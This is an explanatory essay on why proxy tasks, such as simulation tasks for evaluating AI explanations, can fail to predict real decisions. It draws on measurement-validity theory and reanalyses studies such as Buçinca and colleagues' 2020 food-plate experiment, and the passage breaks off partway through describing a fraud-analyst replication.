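# Why proxy tasks in machine learning research can fail to measure what they were designed to measure

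## What a proxy task is and what has to hold for it to work

A proxy task is a task that researchers study in place of the one they care about because it is cheaper, faster or easier to score. Suppose a hospital tries out a program that reads a patient's record, suggests a diagnosis and shows an explanation, such as a list of the symptoms that counted most. The developers want to know whether the explanation helps a doctor decide. To test this directly, they would need enough doctors, and enough cases with an established diagnosis, to compare how well doctors do with and without the explanation. Researchers often instead show people the record and the explanation and ask them to predict the program's answer. A prediction takes a minute and needs little or no medical training, and the developers can score it immediately because they already have the program's answer.

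The *target property* is what the researcher wants to know about, here the usefulness of the explanation to a doctor. The *target task* is the real activity in which that property matters, here diagnosing patients with the program's help. The *proxy task* is predicting the program's answer. A proxy task in which a person predicts a model's output from an explanation is called a *simulation task*. (Engineers also use "proxy task" for a short, cheap training run used to forecast the result of an expensive one.) A *metric* is the rule that turns performance into a number, such as the share of correct predictions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adds a public leaderboard to the definition and gives the example of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten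 digits that a model has to identify. Current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy on MNIST, but that score doesn't show whether the same model could read a prescription.

Researchers use proxy tasks largely to save money and time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that lay participants are easier to find than trained experts and cost less, and that even a study with lay participants takes time, a budget and the approval of an ethics board. Ethics can also rule out the target task itself. For example, researchers should not use an unfinished explanation method in the care of real patients to learn whether it misleads doctors.

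Researchers would have other reasons to use proxy tasks even if research were free. Some properties have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer known independently of the measurement. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced a model's output, usually has none, because there is no separate record of what went on in the network to compare the explanation with. Some target tasks also lie in the future. A researcher who wants a method for inspecting the models of five years from now can only test it on today's models, so the choice is between a proxy and no evidence at all.

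### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted methods for evaluating explanations into three levels, by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

In application-grounded evaluation, experts or other intended users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or students use a program that gives homework hints and then take a test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how well people do with explanations that other people wrote. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the same design for a diagnostic aid and compares the doctors' results with a reasonable baseline.

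Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simplified task. Lay participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what change to the input would change the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property of the model, such as the number of input features it relies on or the depth of a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions), and counts a model with fewer features or a shallower tree as more interpretable.

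Doshi-Velez and Kim use the phrase "proxy tasks" only for evaluation without people. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compare a simulation task with a real decision, and they use the phrase for simplified tasks with people. It seems right to use it for both, since in each case something else stands in for the target task.

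The cheaper levels have their own uses. For a general question, such as what kinds of explanation people can grasp under severe time pressure, an abstract task may be better because the experimenter can hold its complexity constant. Evaluation without people suits a method that is too immature to test on them. It also suits a measure, but only if someone has already validated that measure with people. A paper that reports a sparser model as more interpretable assumes that someone has already shown that people understand sparser models better.

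Studies with people are rare. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, attributes the scarcity of application-grounded studies to the time they take and to each being tied to a single application. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) gathered 18,254 papers by keyword. Of these, 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 (0.7 per cent) ran some form of human study. This figure is rough, because a keyword search picks up papers that only mention explainability in passing, and the filter would have missed studies that described their participants in unusual words. But even if the true share were ten times higher, most of the literature would still contain no evidence from people.

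### From score to decision

Whatever the level, the route from a number to a conclusion runs through five links.

1. Someone defines the target property.
2. The definition becomes a task.
3. The task yields a score.
4. Someone reads the score as evidence of the property.
5. That reading guides a decision.

The published framework closest to this chain is the one that Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrowed from political science. Researchers start with a loose "background concept" and turn it into an explicit definition, then an instrument (annotation guidelines, a classifier, a scoring rule), then measurements, which they must check before anyone relies on them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues object that people in machine learning tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument.

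StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, show what goes wrong without a precise definition. Both relied on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, and started from only a broad description of a stereotype. Wallach and colleagues note that the workers therefore had to use their own ideas about, for instance, whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Two workers can disagree on that while both following the instructions, so a single stereotyping score averages over several different properties.

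Researchers can define an ability clearly and still choose the wrong task to measure it. ImageNet, a benchmark central to image recognition research in the 2010s, gives each photograph one correct label out of 1,000. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of the images have more than one plausible label. For those images, the task is partly to guess which of several true descriptions the annotators chose, which isn't part of recognizing an image in any ordinary sense.

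The scoring rule can also reward worse answers. Because each image had only one label, the ImageNet challenge let a model make five guesses and counted the answer as correct if the label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph of a dog on a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even though all its guesses are sensible.

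Even when the task and the scoring rule are both sound, a score can be misread, because something other than the target property may have produced it. Wallach and colleagues report that scores on some tests of mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers occur in the model's training data. Skill at reasoning shouldn't depend on whether a sum contains a common number, so at least part of those scores reflects familiarity with the numbers.

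Even a correctly interpreted result can lead to a bad decision. An explanation might raise doctors' average accuracy but lower it for patients with a rare disease, and a hospital that looked only at the average would adopt it. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore add separate requirements for the decision rule, which must reflect what is useful, treat subgroups fairly and have no harmful effects on the wider system. A measure also tends to become less informative once people treat it as a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

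Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that measurements *M* and assumptions *A* together imply an inference *I*. The measurements alone imply very little. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, in which the steps of the argument are like the spans of a bridge. If one span fails, the conclusion can fail even if the others hold.

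Statistics supports only part of the inference from a test score to the target property. If the test items are a random sample from a larger population, independent of the model (for example, it didn't train on them), and numerous enough, then the average error on the test approximates the expected error on further items from the same population. A model that gets 80 per cent of 1,000 such items right has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points either way; with 100,000 items, the margin shrinks to a quarter of a point. This calculation doesn't show whether the items require the target property.

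When a proxy task is only weakly connected to what it is meant to measure, researchers can claim less from its results. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet from new photographs, models did roughly 11 to 14 per cent worse on the copy, but their ranking stayed the same. An ImageNet score is therefore poor evidence of how many mistakes a model will make on new images, but it is rather good evidence of which of two models is better, and much research needs only that comparison.

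### Reliability and validity

Psychologists ran into the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and their terms are now standard. *Reliability* is how consistently a repeated measurement gives the same score. Someone who takes the simulation task on Monday and again on Friday should do about equally well. *Validity* concerns what the score is evidence of. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The ImageNet case supports their claim, since the same scores support one inference but not another.

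*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score predicts results on the target task. Cronbach and Meehl's example is an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks. The employer doesn't care about blocks, but the test is worth giving if people who do well on it turn out to be good workers. This is the simplest way to defend a proxy, and a strong one. If the depth of a decision tree reliably predicted how well doctors diagnosed with its help, a hospital could choose trees by depth without having to define "interpretable".

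*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the property it is named after. It matters when no available criterion is fully adequate, which is usually the case for understanding or interpretability. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam (a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 none). This shows that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety. It might instead measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. Ambition becomes an unlikely explanation if the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with coping badly under electric shock, but not with career aims or social class.

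The extra work is useful when conditions change. A correlation alone holds for the situation in which someone measured it. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations nobody has tried, and needs some idea of what the test measures to do so. A validated measure can also become better than the criterion it started from. People first trusted the thermometer because it agreed with how hot things felt, but it proved so much more regular than touch, and fitted the theory of heat so well, that nobody now checks a thermometer by feel.

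Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a procedure. *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same property agree, so two tests of honesty should pick out the same people. *Discriminant validity* means that these tests agree more with each other than with tests of different properties, so that a test of honesty doesn't also measure popularity. Their classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" from the George Washington series. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, while each correlated at .31 to .48 with the part of a general mental alertness test that had the same format. There was little sign of a separate social intelligence for the test to measure.

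Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a property by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. A score can therefore have one without the other. They reprint a case from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The honesty ratings had a reliability of .80, but they correlated at .78 with the ratings of school drive and at only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. The test's own low reliability, .38, explains part of that weak correlation, but measures with reliabilities of .80 and .38 could still correlate at up to about .55 (the square root of their product). Most likely the children had a general good or bad impression of each classmate and reported it consistently under four headings.

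This mistake is easier to make in machine learning because measurements are so easy to repeat. A language model with its randomness switched off gives nearly the same answers every time, so its benchmark score barely changes between runs, regardless of what produced the answers. Cronbach and Meehl also warned that high consistency among the items of a test may lower its validity. Twenty near-copies of one question will get consistent answers but cover only a small part of the property.

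## The 2020 study that compared a proxy task with a real decision

A researcher has to test the same systems on both a proxy task and the target task, then compare the results, to learn whether the proxy predicts results on the target. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard University did this for explanations of an AI's recommendations. They ran an online experiment with a simulation task as the proxy, another in which people made the decision themselves with the AI's help, and a small laboratory study in which people talked through their reasoning. Buçinca's CV lists a Best Paper Award for the work from that year's conference on Intelligent User Interfaces.

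Many researchers had expected people and AI systems to decide better together than either could alone, but several experiments had found such teams doing worse than the AI by itself. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that common ways of evaluating explanations were partly responsible, and they tested two hypotheses:

- Results on a proxy task, where people have to engage with the explanations, may not predict results in a realistic setting, where people concentrate on the decision.
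- People's own reports of trust and preference may not predict how well they perform with the AI.

Both hypotheses are easy to support because they contain the words "may not", so a single clear counterexample is enough. But Buçinca and colleagues point out that researchers who published only simulation results were implicitly assuming that those results would carry over to real decisions, and a counterexample challenges that assumption.

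### The food-plate task

Participants looked at photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. Nutrition suited the study because lay people know something about it and might want an AI's help with it.

Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI and set its accuracy at 75 per cent by having it err on six of the 24 questions. The errors always came on questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, but the plate that went with each error varied from person to person. In each error the AI misidentified food, for example by mistaking apples and beets for avocados and bacon, or churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

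The AI gave two types of explanation. An *inductive* explanation showed photographs of four other plates that the AI classed as similar, and the participant had to work out what they implied about the plate in question. A *deductive* explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized. Each participant saw 12 plates with each type of explanation, in a randomized order, and the AI was wrong about three plates in each set of 12.

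In the proxy experiment, participants saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would answer. Buçinca and colleagues showed the fat content to test people's understanding of the AI, not their knowledge of food. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 183 after removing those who failed attention checks, such as naming the colour of the sky.

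In the decision experiment, participants saw the same plates but not the true fat content, and gave their own answers. The researchers kept 102 of the 113 participants. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone, and 18 had no AI.

### What the two experiments found

People in the proxy experiment predicted the AI's answer with an accuracy of 0.64, whichever type of explanation they saw. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell to 0.40 with inductive explanations and 0.41 with deductive ones.

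Participants did trust the AI more when its explanations were inductive, rating their trust at 3.55 on a five-point scale, against 3.40 for deductive explanations (p = .02, so a gap at least this large would occur about 2 per cent of the time if the type of explanation made no difference). Most of them (62 per cent) chose the inductive AI over the deductive one for judging the fat content of food. They also found the deductive explanations somewhat more demanding, at 2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale. Someone who had run only this experiment would probably have concluded that the two types inform people equally well and that people prefer the inductive ones.

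In the decision experiment, trust and preference went the other way.

| | Proxy: inductive | Proxy: deductive | Decision: inductive | Decision: deductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who trusted this type more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

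Participants also tended to find the deductive explanations more helpful, and 68 per cent picked them when they had to choose. But when the AI was wrong, participants did worse with deductive explanations than with inductive ones. When the AI was right, accuracy was 0.78 with inductive and 0.81 with deductive explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People did much better with any help from the AI than with none. Their accuracy was 0.46 without the AI, 0.68 with only its recommendation, and 0.74 with explanations. The p-value of .02 for the advantage of explanations over the recommendation alone probably understates the uncertainty. The test has 2,014 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the 2,016 answers that 84 people gave, so it treats 24 answers from one person as if they came from 24 people. But people differ in skill, and only 19 of them saw the recommendation alone.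 The comparisons between inductive and deductive explanations don't have this problem, because the researchers compared each person's own results across the two kinds.

Buçinca and colleagues read these results as support for both hypotheses, which seems right for trust and preference. But a developer who ran only the proxy experiment and picked the explanation type people preferred would have chosen inductive explanations, which were also better at helping people catch the AI's errors. Preferences in the realistic experiment would have led the developer to choose deductive explanations instead. This one case is no reason to trust preferences on proxy tasks in general, but it does show that whether a proxy misleads depends on what someone wants to infer from it.

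### Why the team did not beat the AI

The AI was right on 75 per cent of the plates and wrong on 25 per cent. Weighting people's accuracy accordingly gives their overall score with each type of explanation:

- Inductive: 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.743
- Deductive: 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.728

The average is about 0.74, which matches the figure that Buçinca and colleagues report. The AI alone would have scored 0.75. The gap of 0.01 is too small to show that people made the AI's answers worse, but they didn't improve on them. A participant who accepted every recommendation without looking at the plate would have done at least as well as the average participant.

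Over-reliance, which means accepting wrong recommendations, accounts for only part of this. With inductive explanations, people corrected 63 per cent of the AI's errors, which added 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.158 to the AI's score, but they also rejected 22 per cent of its correct recommendations, which subtracted 0.75 × 0.22 = 0.165. With deductive explanations, they gained 0.120 and lost 0.143. In both cases, people lost more by rejecting correct recommendations than they gained by correcting errors.

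Which type of explanation gives the better overall accuracy depends on how often the AI errs, and the experimenters chose that rate. If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of the plates and people behave as they did in the experiment, their accuracy is 0.78 − 0.15*e* with inductive explanations and 0.81 − 0.33*e* with deductive ones, while the AI alone scores 1 − *e*. People would beat the AI once *e* exceeded about 26 per cent with inductive explanations and about 28 per cent with deductive ones. Deductive explanations would give the better overall score if the AI erred on fewer than one plate in six. These thresholds are only illustrative, because people would presumably adjust to a better or worse AI and the difference between 0.78 and 0.81 may be due to chance.

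The same figures give some idea of how inductive explanations affected people's reliance on the AI, because anyone who answers a yes-or-no question wrongly when the AI is wrong has agreed with it. People accepted 78 per cent of correct and 37 per cent of wrong recommendations with inductive explanations, compared with 81 per cent and 52 per cent with deductive ones. They followed the AI less often overall with inductive explanations (about 68 per cent of the time, against 74), but were better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates was 41 points instead of 29.

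It is less clear that people judged poorly when they accepted the AI's wrong recommendations. People without an AI got 46 per cent of the plates right, which is no better than chance. Buçinca and colleagues assigned the AI's errors to plates at random, so the unaided group would also have got about 54 per cent of those plates wrong. People given deductive explanations got 52 per cent of them wrong, so on these averages the AI's bad advice did not leave them worse off than they would have been alone.

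Someone who can't judge fat content but knows that the AI is usually right should accept its advice unless the explanation reveals a mistake. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if participants had the information a rational person would need to find the best answer. They judged that only 10 of 39 studies that reported biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions met this standard. In the food-plate experiment, participants needed to know the AI's accuracy, but Buçinca and colleagues do not mention telling them. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two types of explanation, but it is a reason not to read 52 per cent as a measure of laziness.

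### The explanation by mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the experiments' conflicting results to mental effort. They assume that people avoid hard thinking unless something forces or motivates them. A simulation task requires hard thinking, because nobody can predict the AI's answer from an explanation without studying it. Participants had to study both types of explanation, so they preferred the inductive type, which took less work.

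In the decision task, participants could answer without studying the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists too demanding, skipped them and went along with the AI. They add that people may have thought an AI with harder explanations was more competent, which would explain why they trusted it more.

The data only partly test the idea that people ignored the deductive explanations because they were more demanding. Participants in the proxy experiment rated these explanations as more demanding, and 61 per cent said that the deductive AI required more thinking. But the difference in ratings was only 0.15 on a five-point scale, and the measures listed for the decision experiment do not include mental demand. Buçinca and colleagues also did not report how long people looked at each explanation, or anything else that would show whether they skipped it.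 They inferred that people ignored the deductive explanations from their lower accuracy when the AI was wrong, which is one of the results this idea is supposed to explain.

The account could also be adapted to fit a different result. In this account, greater difficulty makes people like an explanation less in the proxy task but trust the AI more in the decision task. If people had preferred the inductive explanations in both experiments, a general dislike of effort would have explained that too. The idea that the two tasks demand different amounts of attention motivated the experiments, but the published hypotheses don't predict which type of explanation would do better in which task.

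Other research makes the starting assumption reasonable. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose repeatedly between an easier and a harder version of a number task, and they chose the easier one 65 per cent of the time. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found the same aversion to effort across many tasks. But *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports two experiments in which people were roughly indifferent between two levels of difficulty, possibly because the levels were so similar. Participants in the 2020 study also rated the inductive and deductive explanations as similar in difficulty.

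The most suggestive evidence for the effort account came from the laboratory study. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task with explanations while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions. Buçinca and colleagues expected their preferences to match those in the decision experiment, but they matched those in the proxy experiment instead. Eight participants preferred the inductive explanations, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. Several said the deductive explanations made them think harder.

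Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk made people examine the explanations, as a simulation task does. If so, a standard research method had made the decision task more like the proxy task. These participants also agreed with wrong recommendations more often when the explanations were inductive, the reverse of the result in the decision experiment. This is roughly what one would expect if talking made them read the ingredient lists that others had skipped.

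But eleven coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as eight to three about 23 per cent of the time. Graduate students in a laboratory also differ from Mechanical Turk workers in more than whether they talk, and the study had no silent group from the same population for comparison. Research on thinking aloud gives the interpretation only partial support. In *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that just thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance, whereas having to describe or explain thoughts improved it. The interviewers in the food-plate study did ask participants to explain how they thought each AI worked, but the striking result concerned preference, which an analysis of performance doesn't settle.

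People may simply have trusted the AI less when they noticed more of its errors, which would explain the reversal in trust without assuming that anyone avoided effort. In the decision experiment, people caught more of the AI's errors when the explanations were inductive, and seeing an AI mistake churros for fries is a good reason to trust it less. In the proxy experiment, people recognized the AI's errors equally often with both types of explanation, so errors gave them no reason to trust either type less than the other. This doesn't explain why inductive explanations helped people catch more errors only in the decision experiment, and effort may still be the reason.

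Later work has strengthened the general idea more than this particular application of it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people over-relied less on an AI when the interface pushed them to think for themselves, as the effort account predicts. Buçinca's doctoral dissertation, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support* (2025), still rests on the claim that people don't consistently engage with an AI's advice.

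### How secure the disagreement is

Buçinca and colleagues tested each experiment separately and report no test that compares the two. This matters because a significant result in one experiment may not differ significantly from a non-significant result in another. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, gives an example with effects of 25 and 10 in two experiments, each with a standard error of 10 (the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate). Only the effect of 25 is significant. But the difference between the effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be chance.

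In the proxy experiment, 62 per cent of the 183 participants preferred inductive explanations, compared with 37 per cent of the 65 in the decision experiment. The difference of 25 points has a standard error of about 7, so it is far larger than chance would normally produce. The gap in trust ratings between the two types of explanation also changed from one experiment to the other, by 0.39 points, which is a little over three standard errors.

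The evidence on performance is weaker. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation in either experiment. The experiments gave different results only on the plates where the AI was wrong. On those plates, inductive explanations had an accuracy advantage of 0.15 in the decision experiment and none in the proxy experiment. Each of the 65 people saw three such plates per type, which gives 195 answers per type. An advantage of 0.15 is therefore about 29 more correct answers, or less than half a plate per person. The published figures are too rounded for an exact calculation, but the difference between the experiments is roughly two to two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

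The proxy task may also have been too insensitive to detect a difference. Because participants could see the true fat content, they could have ignored the explanations and predicted that the AI would always be right. That would have given them an accuracy of 0.75, but they scored 0.64. Since their accuracy on the AI's errors was 0.40, they must have predicted the AI's answer correctly on only about 72 per cent of the plates where it was right, even though the true answer was on the screen. Many of them were evidently confused, inattentive or suspicious of the AI. With that much noise in the scores, two explanations of different quality can easily have the same average.

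Displaying the true answer also changed what the task measured. On the plates where the AI was wrong, the explanation pointed to a different answer from the one displayed as true. To predict the AI's answer correctly, people had to set aside what they knew to be true and work out the AI's mistake from its explanation. A doctor using a diagnostic program isn't shown the true diagnosis. A simulation task without the true answer might have agreed better with the decision task, or worse, but the study doesn't show which.

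The two experiments differed in other ways too. Buçinca and colleagues recruited separate samples rather than randomly assigning people to predict or decide. They paid $2 for about seven minutes of predictions and $5 for about ten minutes of decisions. Participants rated their trust after every 12 plates in the proxy experiment and after every four in the decision experiment. In the decision experiment, the explanations also included the AI's answer. The tasks themselves required some of these differences, since a person can't predict a recommendation that is already on the screen. They did not require the differences in payment, the timing of the trust question or the display of the true fat content, any of which might have contributed to the reversal.

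Buçinca and colleagues state that they repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and got the same main results in terms of significance. A chance reversal of trust and preference would be unlikely to appear twice, so the replication is good evidence that the reversal was not due to chance. It also makes the advantage on AI errors more credible, if that result was among those replicated. However, they report the replication in a single sentence, without numbers of participants or effect sizes. Because the setup was nearly identical, it also repeated nearly all the differences between the two tasks, so the replication can't show which difference caused the reversal. To find that out, a study would have to assign people at random to predict or decide, show the true fat content to half of each group, and record how long they spent on the explanations.

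### What one task with two explanation types can establish

The study shows that people can trust and prefer one explanation when they predict an AI's answers and another when they use its advice. Anyone who chooses between two explanation designs by how much people like them in a simulation task therefore has to give a reason to think that the preference would hold when people use the AI's advice. The study also provides somewhat weaker evidence that people in a decision task can prefer the explanation that is less useful when the AI is wrong.

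The study cannot show how often proxy tasks and real decisions rank explanations differently. Two explanation types can be ranked in only two ways, so even a worthless proxy would agree with the target task about half the time, and even a very good one would sometimes disagree. Estimating how well simulation tasks predict decisions would require testing many more explanation designs. The large number of participants doesn't solve this problem. A small p-value supports the prediction that other people would respond similarly to the same plates and the same two kinds of explanation, but it doesn't support extending the result to a third kind of explanation or to X-rays.

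The result may not extend to experts. The participants did no better than chance on their own, whereas a doctor may know enough to spot a bad recommendation even when the explanation doesn't reveal the problem. The simulated AI's explanations also revealed its errors to someone who looked closely, but a real model's explanation may give no sign of an error. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the right kind of AI support depends on the task and on what evidence people have for checking the AI's output. If so, the ranking of explanations would probably change from one decision task to another, not only between decisions and predictions.

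The decision task was itself a stand-in. Buçinca and colleagues call it the "actual" task and place it at the application-grounded level, reasoning that lay people are the intended users of a nutrition aid. But the participants weren't going to eat the food, and their payment, as described, didn't depend on correct answers. The study therefore compares a simulation task with a more realistic experiment, and leaves open how well that experiment predicts what people do with a nutrition app at dinner.

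Buçinca and colleagues still see a place for inexpensive proxy tasks, because realistic experiments take so much time and money that requiring them everywhere might slow the field down. They want to know why the two kinds of task give different results so that someone can design an inexpensive task that predicts real use. Their data leave the effort account largely untested, but it may be the most useful part of the study for this purpose because it identifies something a designer could change: whether the task lets people ignore the explanation.

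## When people behave differently in the test than in the target task

A simulation task makes people study an explanation that they might skip when making a decision. Buçinca and colleagues accounted for their conflicting results this way. Besides affecting attention, a test's design determines who takes part, the consequences of a mistake, and what people know when they answer. Any of these can change which of two systems looks better.

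Suppose explanation A raises accuracy by 10 points among people who read it, and explanation B by 6. In a test that makes everyone read the explanation, A ranks higher. At work, perhaps only 30 per cent of people read A, because it is long, while 80 per cent read B. The average gains are then 0.3 × 10 = 3 points for A and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points for B. The ranking can also flip if A helps only novices, prevents only minor mistakes, or tells people something they would already know in a real case. But if people at work read both explanations half as often as in the test, A still ranks higher. A proxy task can therefore be quite unrealistic and still rank systems correctly, provided the lack of realism affects them all about equally.

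### Predicting a model and deciding with it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. The model multiplied each feature, such as floor area, by a fixed weight and added the results. It used two features for some people and eight for others. Some people could see the weights (a "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). The versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

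In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. They found the clear two-feature model the easiest to predict, but they followed it no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although they would have done better on typical apartments by accepting the model's price. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 in how closely people followed the two models, so it would probably have detected a large one.

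The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't (p = .003). A developer who relied on the simulation scores would have picked the clear two-feature model, even though it didn't improve people's estimates for ordinary apartments and made them worse for this one.

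This harm depended on details of the procedure. It reappeared in a second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, but not in a third, where people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. It returned in a fourth, where people no longer priced the apartments first, but it essentially vanished for those who saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. If so, a researcher who happened to include such a message in the test would have concluded that showing the weights was harmless.

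The simulation task did identify the worst of the four versions. People found the clear eight-feature model the hardest to predict, and they also made their least accurate price estimates with it. This suggests that a simulation task may be good enough to reject a confusing design, even if it can't pick the best of the others. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

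### Ratings and performance

Asking people how good an explanation is is even easier. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such ratings correlate with success in a simulation task. They tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates, using one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They chose cases that the model got right and wrong equally often, so nobody could do well by assuming it was right, as people could in the food-plate experiment. In one version of the task, students saw the model's answer and an explanation, rated the explanation from 1 to 7, and predicted the model's answer to an altered input.

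Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the ratings predicted success. They estimated that a rise in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. Both ranges include zero, but they also include effects large enough to make ratings useful, and Hase and Bansal note that they have not shown that there is no association.

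The averages for each method are also mixed. For incomes, students gave the highest rating (5.36) to LIME, which approximates the model near a single case with a simple weighted sum. LIME was also the only method that clearly helped, raising accuracy by 11 points. But students gave the second-highest rating (5.10) to a combination of several methods that raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Simulation is itself a proxy task, so even if its results agreed perfectly with the ratings, that would not show that either one predicts good decisions.

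*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared ratings with how well people did a task on their own. Online participants practised chess puzzles with an AI adviser, then tried five without it. During practice, one group received only recommended moves. A second group also received empty explanations, for example that the move was the most advantageous, which the recommendation already implied. A third group received useful explanations, for example that the pawn would attack the king and a rook at once.

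In the survey, the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the adviser or the perceived power of its explanations. But in the test, people who had received useful explanations scored 0.129 on average, compared with 0.102 for those given empty ones (p = .02). The score combines speed with the number of moves. Someone who solved a two-move puzzle without mistakes would score 0.129 in about 30 seconds and 0.102 in about 48. Scores on the practice puzzles would not have revealed the difference, since they were 0.126 with useful explanations and 0.130 with empty ones.

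Shymanski and colleagues treat the similar survey answers as support for their hypothesis that the two kinds of explanation are equally satisfying. But with only about 30 people per group, the survey could easily have missed a modest difference. They also dropped incomplete, slow and error-filled attempts, which cut the test data from 371 attempts to 208. People given useful explanations did not do significantly better than people given none (p = 0.110). The ratings would not have helped anyone choose between the explanations, but the study is weak evidence that the useful ones were better than no explanation.

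### A fraud experiment under working conditions

Researchers can try to avoid these problems by testing experts on their own job. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional fraud analysts review real transactions from an online retailer. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with a risk score from the retailer's model, and finally the data and score with an explanation of the score. The explanations came from LIME and two other methods, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and listed the six features that most influenced the score.

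Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer, model and analysts but new transactions. They made these changes:

- Fraud made up 15 per cent of the transactions, the actual rate, instead of 50 per cent.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work, instead of only accepting or declining it.
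- The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions.
- Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions used fake explanations, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- Analysts answered the same questions about their confidence and information in every condition, and gave interviews at the end.

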